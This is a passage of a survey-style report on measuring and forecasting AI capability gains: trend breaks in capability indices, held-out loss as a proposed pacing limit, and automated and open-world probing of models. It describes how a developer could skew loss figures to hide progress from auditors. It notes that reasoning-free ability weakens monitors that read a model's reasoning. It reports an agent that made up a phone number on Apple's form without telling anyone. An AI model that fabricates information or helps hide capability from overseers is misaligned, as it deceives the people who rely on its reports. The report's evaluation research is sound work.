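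Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't learn confidential methods. Even people who saw the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

The AECI graph was one of the few pieces of public evidence left, and it drew objections. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it without METR's trend lines and then with separate lines for each family of models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well. dprkay accepts that progress may now be twice as fast but suspects that the speedup was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise. The index may also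 be biased towards straight lines, since people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

Another objection is about the cause of the breaks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by splitting the public index by company. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody attributes the first break to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The second break may have come from Anthropic making the same change in training later.

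Epoch's public scores contain a break for Anthropic, though its size is uncertain. The company's best ECI score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, or 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 5, scored slightly lower on 24 July. Extending the second period to that date reduces the rate to 19 points a year and the ratio to 1.4. These rates are slopes of straight lines between endpoints rather than fitted trends, but they show how much one release can change the estimate.

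In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much research would have to speed up to explain the break. Progress depends on better algorithms and more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by perhaps ten times once the easier ideas have run out. Anthropic's staff now report a speed-up of about twelve times. The match is suggestive, but Todd notes that an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

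### What an evaluator can do with a break

The cause matters because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on it. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and research automation plausibly explains the difference. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The trend is evidence only for the first condition, and it leaves that condition unsettled because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2. METR needed interviews and internal records to assess the second condition.

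Those 5.8 points don't show which abilities improved, because they would have looked the same if Mythos Preview had gained them in chemistry or law instead of programming, as long as the index tested those subjects. They are good evidence that something about Anthropic's models or their training had changed, and a good reason to search more widely for unknown abilities.

The warning also comes late, because a developer can't place a model on the index until the model can take the tests, and one model can't establish a new slope. METR dates Anthropic's faster trend from October 2025, but the first conspicuous point didn't appear until April 2026, and METR didn't publish evidence that the change had lasted until November, thirteen months after the faster trend began. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR judged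 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

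## Held-out loss and compression compared with measured ability

An index like AECI can score a model only after the company has finished training it. Held-out loss is available at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of these losses, so outsiders can now compare them with what the models could do.

### How a prediction becomes a smaller file

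Arithmetic coding, a standard way to compress text using a model's predictions, stores the text as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among all the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It keeps the stretch for the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last stretch is 1/64 long, and about six binary digits are enough to identify it. A decoder with the same model recovers the text by making the same divisions and finding which token's stretch contains the number at each step.

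A text of T tokens therefore takes

bits = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p_T = T × loss / ln 2,

plus at most two bits for rounding, however long the text is. In the example the loss is 1.39 nats per token and T is 3, which gives the same 6 bits.

Better compression also implies better prediction. There are only two one-bit codes, four two-bit codes and so on, so a compressor has to assign its short codes to the texts it treats as likely. Compressing a text to b bits amounts to giving it a probability of about 2^−b, so a program that compresses better also predicts better.

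The count excludes the model itself, which may be far larger than the text, so it means little for text the model has memorised.

### Bits per character

Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If a company's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) cuts words into smaller pieces, the model makes more predictions and most of them are easier, so the average loss falls even if the compressed file is no smaller. To compare such models, researchers divide by the length of the text instead:

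bits per character = loss / (ln 2 × average characters per token).

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on some text, with tokens that average 4 characters, and model B has a loss of 1.6 nats per token, with tokens that average 3. A compresses the text better, at 0.72 bits per character compared with 0.77 for B, even though B has the lower loss per token.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A single limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they should. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, which is true if both companies run their models on the same text. So far they have used different private texts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for this reason,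 Kaplan cautions that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

### Loss against known benchmarks

Researchers outside the large companies had already compared loss with ability. Xia and colleagues (2022) used saved checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models with the same perplexity did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, whatever their size, and perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than its size or training compute did. The models also learned in a similar order. Early in training, they all gave rising probabilities to sentences that were grammatical but contained made-up content. The small models did not get past this stage, while the larger ones eventually gave such sentences lower probabilities.

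Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All used the same mix of English and Chinese text and the same tokenizer, so their losses were directly comparable. Models with equal loss again had about equal scores. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. The two exams still showed this pattern under the Brier score, a smoother measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make some other jumps disappear.

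These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that models with nearly equal loss can differ in ability. But Du and colleagues' models shared one training recipe, while Liu and colleagues changed the objective or kept training after the loss had levelled off. Equal loss is better evidence of equal ability when the models were trained in the same way.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many bits per character about 30 public models from many organisations needed to compress recent web pages, Python code and mathematical papers. It compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, and the relationship was close to linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

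All three teams compared loss with existing benchmarks. A close fit between loss and an average of known tests does not show that loss will change when a model gains an ability those tests don't cover. The turn at 2.2 nats appears only in the exam scores, not in the loss itself. The 2.2 figure also applies only to one text and one tokenizer, so a company that measures loss on its own code can't use it.

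### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that the loss was about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had a lower loss. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, reaching 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

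These changes are small in everyday terms. Between GPT-4o, which had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 0.40 to 0.47, and the compressed code shrank by 16%. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) stresses that the loss measures token prediction, not task completion, but finds it striking how well the loss still tracks the models' performance in real use.

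According to 杨, Pachocki matches levels of loss with abilities, including fluent conversation at 0.99, efficient step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and transformative skill in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics below 0.8. At about 0.76, models began solving open mathematical problems one after another.

OpenAI could draw up this list only after finding out what each model could do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 had similar losses, so the levels are also less distinct than they look. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's loss might have mistaken the model for another GPT-4.5.

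Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list in a post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Companies' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss does not correspond to any test result that an evaluator could act on.
- Later training can improve a model without lowering its loss.
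- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

No model could reach a loss of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer gave to a variable. The lowest loss a model could reach, the floor, is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3 nats, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 24% of the loss that any model could remove, and if it is 0.6, the step removed 47%. As 杨 explains, a tiny drop near the floor could therefore come with a very large gain in ability. An alarm set for drops of a fixed size would become less sensitive as models improved, and the evaluator would not know by how much.

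### Why the curve bent in 2026

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, as it did for AECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly four to ten.

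One explanation is that research has sped up. Mowshowitz sees the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating, and Pachocki writes that AI now contributes ideas for pretraining algorithms. According to 杨, Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in those algorithms could come in quick succession as early as 2027.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that delayed scaling explains most of the bend. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It solved the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together at once. The company could then apply a backlog of ordinary human research and use computing power that had outgrown its earlier training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another very large run, which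 outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the average over the flat years and the steep months together is a better guide to the underlying pace than either period alone. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.229 nats, or 0.057 a year. That is more than twice METR's earlier rate but about a third of the later one.

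Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI would not affect it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest press report of Kaplan's charts, gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 nats a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 nats a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, about twice as fast.

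According to Techkoll, METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat start. This is consistent with the idea that something common to both companies roughly doubled the pace and that OpenAI's catching up accounts for much of the rest. The common factor could be AI assistance, but the loss curves alone can't confirm it.

The bend could also come partly from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average (an invented figure), a model of the same quality would show about 5% more loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal 0.861 in GPT-4's units, and correcting for this would make the flat stretch less flat and the bend less sharp. This mistake could not explain the fall since February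 2026, unless OpenAI has since changed to shorter tokens and failed to correct for that too.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Chance is an unlikely cause. Even with only 10,000 tokens, and if the difference between two models varied by about 1 nat from token to token, the standard error would be 0.01, much smaller than the drop of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra.

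Bias in the test text is harder to rule out, because more data of the same kind would not remove it. Raschka mentions choosing the share of code in the training data as one unglamorous way to improve pretraining. A larger share would lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the model got no better at anything else.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they judged that loss on a fixed text could not compare the models fairly, so they used the combined score from ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If better data has contributed as much at OpenAI, the changes in its training data make its models' losses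 hard to compare. Patel and Han suspect that data matters less for large models, which can train on poor text without much harm. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing losses on several kinds of text besides code.

### Four models as a test of sensitivity

Kaplan's reply of 4 December 2026 puts Anthropic's AECI scores for OpenAI's models beside the losses that OpenAI had published. 机器之心 and Faisal both report the main figures:

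| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002 nats, a drop no larger than the chance differences between repeated training runs in some of the small-model experiments. Most of the index gain came from the reinforcement learning that turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress, which a developer who watched only the loss would have missed.

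Held-out loss was bound to miss the ability that reinforcement learning adds, but the comparison shows how large that addition can be. The scores don't depend on Anthropic's index alone, since Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 scores of 142.7 and 147.1, similar to those on Anthropic's index.

Lower loss went with higher ability between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower and its score was 10 points higher. But GPT-4.5 also had a lower loss than o1 and o3, which both scored higher than it did. As Kaplan points out, a limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan's general rule is that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum.

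The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The company's later models fit the loss curve much better:

| Anthropic model (2026) | Loss on Anthropic's text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
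| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation across these seven models is −0.95, about the same as Huang and colleagues found, and only the August model is out of order. But anything else that improved steadily between June and November would correlate with the index just as well, including Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Loss seems to reflect broad gains from pretraining, but seven models from one company over half a year can't show how much of the rise in ability came from pretraining.

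Loss is still a better indicator of ability than training compute, another measure that needs no list of abilities. California's and New York's laws on advanced models both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, were trained with fewer operations than that. Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that a model's total compute is now a much poorer guide to its ability than its loss.

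### Was the ability already there?

Pachocki could answer that loss did reflect the reasoning models' abilities. According to 杨, Pachocki thinks prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that the pretrained model already has. GPT-4 could already reason step by step, and OpenAI built o1 and its successors on that ability. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would then have been the real signal of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning later brought out.

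This is the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, and the experiments on small models support each side on different tasks. Even if Pachocki is right, loss gave poor warning of when the ability would matter. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the first reasoning models in September 2024, and loss hardly changed in between. A safety team would have had eighteen months' notice that some ability might be latent, but the loss would not have indicated that the ability was reasoning or that it was about to appear.

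The measure's main advantage is that a company can take it before the later training that might make a model dangerous, and Kaplan wants to keep it as an early warning for that reason. It also never saturates the way a benchmark does. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### An acceleration that the indices do not show

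The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss began falling several times as fast as before, but according to a METR research note of 5 December, neither Epoch's index nor METR's Capability Index shows a matching change in trend.

The METR note suggests that a model's score depends on how well it predicts and how well it uses a long answer. A model that works through a problem over thousands of tokens can score well even if its pretraining is ordinary, and both indices let models write as much as they need. From GPT-4o to o3, the scores of OpenAI's models rose mainly because the models made better use of long answers. If pretraining has since become the main source of gains, the loss would fall faster without the index rising faster. Techkoll adds that METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports and that this one is only a hypothesis.

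If the note is right, the bend correctly signals better pretraining but doesn't mean that overall ability was growing seven times as fast. Another possibility is that pretraining gave the models abilities that none of the benchmarks cover. The loss would then fall while the scores showed nothing unusual. A developer would want a signal like the bend in that case, but the loss and score curves look the same under both explanations, so comparing them can't show which is correct.

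A test could partly separate them. If METR's hypothesis is right, results on tasks that models must answer without first writing out any reasoning should show a break in early 2026. Some related evidence comes from Kaplan, who acknowledges, according to 机器之心, that OpenAI has found models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This is about as close as loss comes to indicating a particular kind of ability. The ability matters for safety because many systems that monitor models for misbehaviour do so by reading their reasoning.

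### How a developer could hide a gain

A company that uses loss privately to search for new abilities has no reason to distort it. But if loss became a shared limit, as Pachocki proposes, companies would benefit from a loss figure that made their models look worse than they are.

Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, making its loss infinite (−ln 0). A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer lowers the probability of those tokens until the loss on each is about 13.8 nats instead of 1. The average loss rises by about 0.013 nats, enough to hide about a month of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

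Some changes might not be cheating. Larsen and colleagues ask how an auditor should treat a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, or that adopts an unusual tokenizer. Kaplan also mentions changes to the learning rate at the end of training and objectives borrowed from image generators. These changes could make the loss look worse while leaving the finished model just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so making it worse costs a company almost nothing, while lowering its benchmark scores would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

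Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They think auditors would catch the crude tricks, and they support a limit on loss despite its faults. Davidmanheim also considers a pretrained model's loss harder to game than most alternatives.

A limit could make loss less informative even if every company measured it honestly. Kaplan expects companies would respond by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning. More of the gain in ability would then come from the stage that loss does not measure.

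### A date without a description

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also uses the curve to forecast further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

The timing depends on which explanation of the bend is right. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, the three rates give very different dates:

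| Fall in loss per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (METR's fit since February 2026) | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.057 (average since GPT-3.5) | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.022 (METR's fit before February 2026) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

A safety team could use the earliest of these dates to decide when to have testers and computing power ready. The curve doesn't show which ability is coming, so the team would need another way to decide what to test. New abilities might also arrive without the loss reaching that range. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher from the pretrained models they already have through later training alone, which would leave the loss unchanged.

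## Open-ended probing by people and by models

When a curve shows that a model has changed but not how, a safety team can try the model on many different tasks and see what it does. People already do this with every new model. They ask it to count the letters in "strawberry" or give it their favourite riddles, and they tell others about whatever surprises them. But a few people can try only a tiny part of what a model might do, so researchers have started giving the job to other models. They have also given models single large tasks in the real world and studied everything the models did along the way.

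### A model that invents tests for another model

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a system called ACD. One language model, the scientist, makes up tests for another, the subject, which can be a copy of the same model. Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist sees a task that the subject has already solved and summaries of some others. It then writes a new "task family", a short Python program containing two versions of a task, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule.
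2. The subject makes a trial attempt. The scientist sees the result and can revise the program up to five times to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. A model compares the new task with the five most similar ones in an archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task five times. ACD records a success if at least 60% of the attempts pass and a failure otherwise, and the task joins the archive in either case.

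If a task has a single right answer, the scoring rule can be ordinary code. For a poem or a legal argument, the program sends the subject's answer to a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The novelty check depends partly on whether the subject succeeded, so a task on a familiar topic can still enter the archive if the result was unexpected.

### GPT-4o examines itself

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both scientist and subject. ACD kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each task kept. The judge's success rates varied widely between groups:

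| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and drafting legal texts | 41 | 100% |
| Writing and debugging code | 60 | 95% |
| Moving and transforming shapes | 51 | 75% |
| Solving and creating puzzles | 104 | 70% |
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 55% |

Some of the failures were on very easy tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. In another task, it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

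The surprising successes are less convincing. GPT-4o may have memorized the answer to one that Lu and colleagues highlight, a logic puzzle about five houses. They call it a new variant of Einstein's riddle that they could not find online, but the clues they print are those of the zebra puzzle, which has been in circulation since 1962. In another, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. It described a plain pyramid with a height of 3 units and also a total height of 5, which is impossible.

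ACD also could not identify the surprising results by itself. Lu and colleagues asked paid participants which results surprised them, and the participants chose about 37% of the tasks, far too many to be useful. They then asked a model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often differed from the researchers' own, and they ended up selecting the examples by hand. A safety team using ACD would also have to sort through over a thousand results with no reliable way to rank them.

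### Can the judge recognise success?

Lu and colleagues checked the tasks and the scoring by showing a sample to online participants who had used language models before. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly agreed with the judge's (an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1), though the judge marked answers correct slightly too often.

Agreement was weaker on tasks that participants rated very difficult. According to the participants, GPT-4o succeeded much less often as tasks got harder, but the success rate the judge gave it hardly changed. The participants' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they had at most two minutes per task, which is too little time to check a mathematical proof.

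The judge also rejected some correct answers. It marked GPT-4o wrong for giving 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, and for giving a correct formula for the volume of a cone with its top cut off. Lu and colleagues attribute some mistakes of this kind to trouble extracting the answer from the response.

Two of the highlighted successes don't answer the question. One task asks for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, but the response is about Ithkuil, a different one. Another asks for a language for an underwater species that perceives by echolocation, but GPT-4o's response describes the Chromavores, who live on a gaseous planet and communicate through the quantum states of particles. The judge may have passed answers to the wrong question, or the paper may have printed some answers beside the wrong version of a task, since each task family has two versions. A printing error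 would also cast doubt on one of the failures, in which GPT-4o was asked to build a cipher from the names of colours but used animals instead.

These errors matter more when the aim is to find new abilities. If a subject can do something that the judge cannot, the judge may mark correct work as wrong, and ACD will record the new ability as a failure.

### The limits of what a scientist can imagine

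ACD can find an ability only if the scientist model generates a task that uses it, so the choice of scientist matters. When Lu and colleagues repeated the run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, ACD kept 2,873 tasks, more than twice as many as before, in 46 groups. Many were on topics that GPT-4o had rarely covered as the scientist, such as quantum biology and music based on synaesthesia. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists together.

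They also ran ACD three times with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, for 500 rounds each, and got similar collections of tasks. They take this as a sign that ACD finds a stable "capability signature" of the subject. However, a scientist model that tends to propose the same kinds of tasks would also produce similar collections, whatever the subject could do.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new. Lu and colleagues conclude that ACD had not found everything GPT-4o could do. But a proposal on a new topic does not always test a new ability. A model that can write a riddle about gravity can probably write one about magnetism, and both tasks might pass the novelty check.

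The scientist is also limited by its training data. GPT-4o's ended in October 2023, so the model could hardly have proposed a task that depended on a later discovery. This limit matters less for finding weaknesses. With GPT-4o as the scientist, ACD found that the newer but much smaller Llama 3 8B could get stuck on a logic puzzle, repeating the same two deductions until it ran out of tokens.

All the tasks were text only, with one question and one response of at most 1,000 tokens, so they would not have revealed an ability that takes hours of work with tools. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar loop to create new models by merging existing ones, using the invented tasks to select which models to keep.

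### Looking for differences between two models

A developer with a new model mainly wants to know what it can do that the old one couldn't, and one way to find out is to run both on the same archive of tasks. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B and found that it was much weaker than GPT-4o at multi-step reasoning but closer in creative writing. This method works well for showing what a weaker model lacks, but it can show what a stronger model has gained only if the archive already contains tasks that the older model failed.

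Kempf and colleagues used a language model to describe how two models' answers differed on 1,000 prompts from real users. The method correctly detected that a model with planted bad behaviour gave risky and harmful advice, even though this showed in only 3.4% of the test prompts. It missed another planted change, which made a model assume that the user was a woman. Few of the prompts could bring out this assumption.

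Kempf and colleagues then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Nobody had documented these changes, but they are in style, not ability. If only one prompt in 100,000 requires a new ability, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation cannot show which real differences the method missed.

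A developer could improve these odds by training the prober. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that answer questions about images. It used reinforcement learning to train an "auditor" to write questions and alter pictures so that a target model would disagree with a group of reference models. After training, 91.1% of the auditor's attempts exposed a real error in a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 21.4% without training. The auditor also found kinds of question, such as counting objects and naming colours, on which a 28-billion-parameter model did worse than the 3-billion one.

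The method is designed to find weaknesses. It assumes that the target is almost always wrong when it disagrees with all the reference models. This assumption would fail if the target had an ability that none of the reference models had, and the auditor's training would then treat the target's correct answers as errors. Someone searching for new abilities could keep the trained auditor but would need an independent way to check whether the target or the reference models were right.

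*TIDE* (2026) takes a more modest approach and divides the questions in existing benchmarks into narrow skills. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and 86.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but 61.9% and 81.0% on its questions about anatomical structure. Those last two percentages would fit a group of only 21 questions, with GPT-5.4 answering 13 correctly and Claude 17. This was the largest gap in any group, and chance alone will produce some large gaps when there are many small groups. *TIDE* can reveal a change that an overall score hides, but only in skills that the benchmark already tests.

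### Large tasks in the real world

Most of these methods use short questions, because a model can write and score thousands of them cheaply. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for the opposite: a few long, messy tasks that people study closely. They describe open-world evaluations by five features, none of which is decisive alone:

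- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in when something irrelevant to the ability blocks the agent, such as a test to prove that it is human.
- The evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs, not by calculating a score.

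They survey ten such evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. The results were often impressive and flawed at the same time:

| Evaluation | Length | Cost | What the agents achieved | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a C compiler | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | It compiled the Linux kernel | Past about 100,000 lines, fixing bugs broke other features |
| Writing a web browser | 1 week | $10,000 to $50,000 | It displayed real websites | It was far from the quality of a finished product |
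| Running a small shop | Weeks | Not disclosed | It made a weekly profit in the second phase | People talked the agent into giving away stock |
| Pursuing open-ended goals as a group (AI Village) | Months | About $50,000 a year | The agents built word games and started a newsletter | They often invented facts and went round in circles |
| Playing *Pokémon* | Weeks | Not disclosed | The agent won battles and advanced the story | It was stuck in one area for about 80 hours |

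A benchmark might have scored several of these as failures. Kapoor and colleagues argue that for early warning, it is more useful to know the most an agent can do with a large budget and some help, because abilities that now appear only under good conditions may soon become common.

They tested this themselves by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy of publishing than in the programming. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

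People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one was due to the agent's error: it lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision.

In the logs, the researchers found behaviour they had not set out to test. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up without telling anyone. While waiting for the review, it also cut its own running costs from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. A test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed both.

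### How early the warning is, and how reliable

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that app stores should prepare for agents to submit apps in large numbers, and they told Apple four weeks before publishing their results. They did not measure how long an ability takes to spread after a demonstration like this, so the real lead time is unknown. It may have been short, since Apple's reviews already seemed to be slowing by March 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues think programming agents may have been one cause.

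Someone also had to choose the task. The researchers suspected that agents might soon be able to publish apps, and the experiment confirmed it. This kind of experiment is a good way to check a suspicion, but only the logs could have revealed something nobody had suspected.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Repeating the experiment 20 times would narrow the range, but at the same cost per run it would cost $20,000 and require 20 submissions to Apple. Kapoor and colleagues accept that evaluations like theirs cannot reliably rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

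It may not even be possible to repeat an experiment exactly, because websites and rules change, and a later agent could read about the first experiment online, including the logs that the researchers published. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. Many of the write-ups come only from the people who ran the experiment. A long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, which makes the logs hard to check, and nobody noticed the invented phone number until after the event.

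### What share of abilities does probing find?

Nobody has a complete list of what GPT-4o can do, so ACD's 1,330 tasks give no measure of its sensitivity.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. The same method can estimate how many abilities a model has, including those not yet found. If one search finds 60 abilities, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every ability is equally easy to find. But two language models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same abilities, so their findings would overlap more than those of independent searches and the estimate would be too low.

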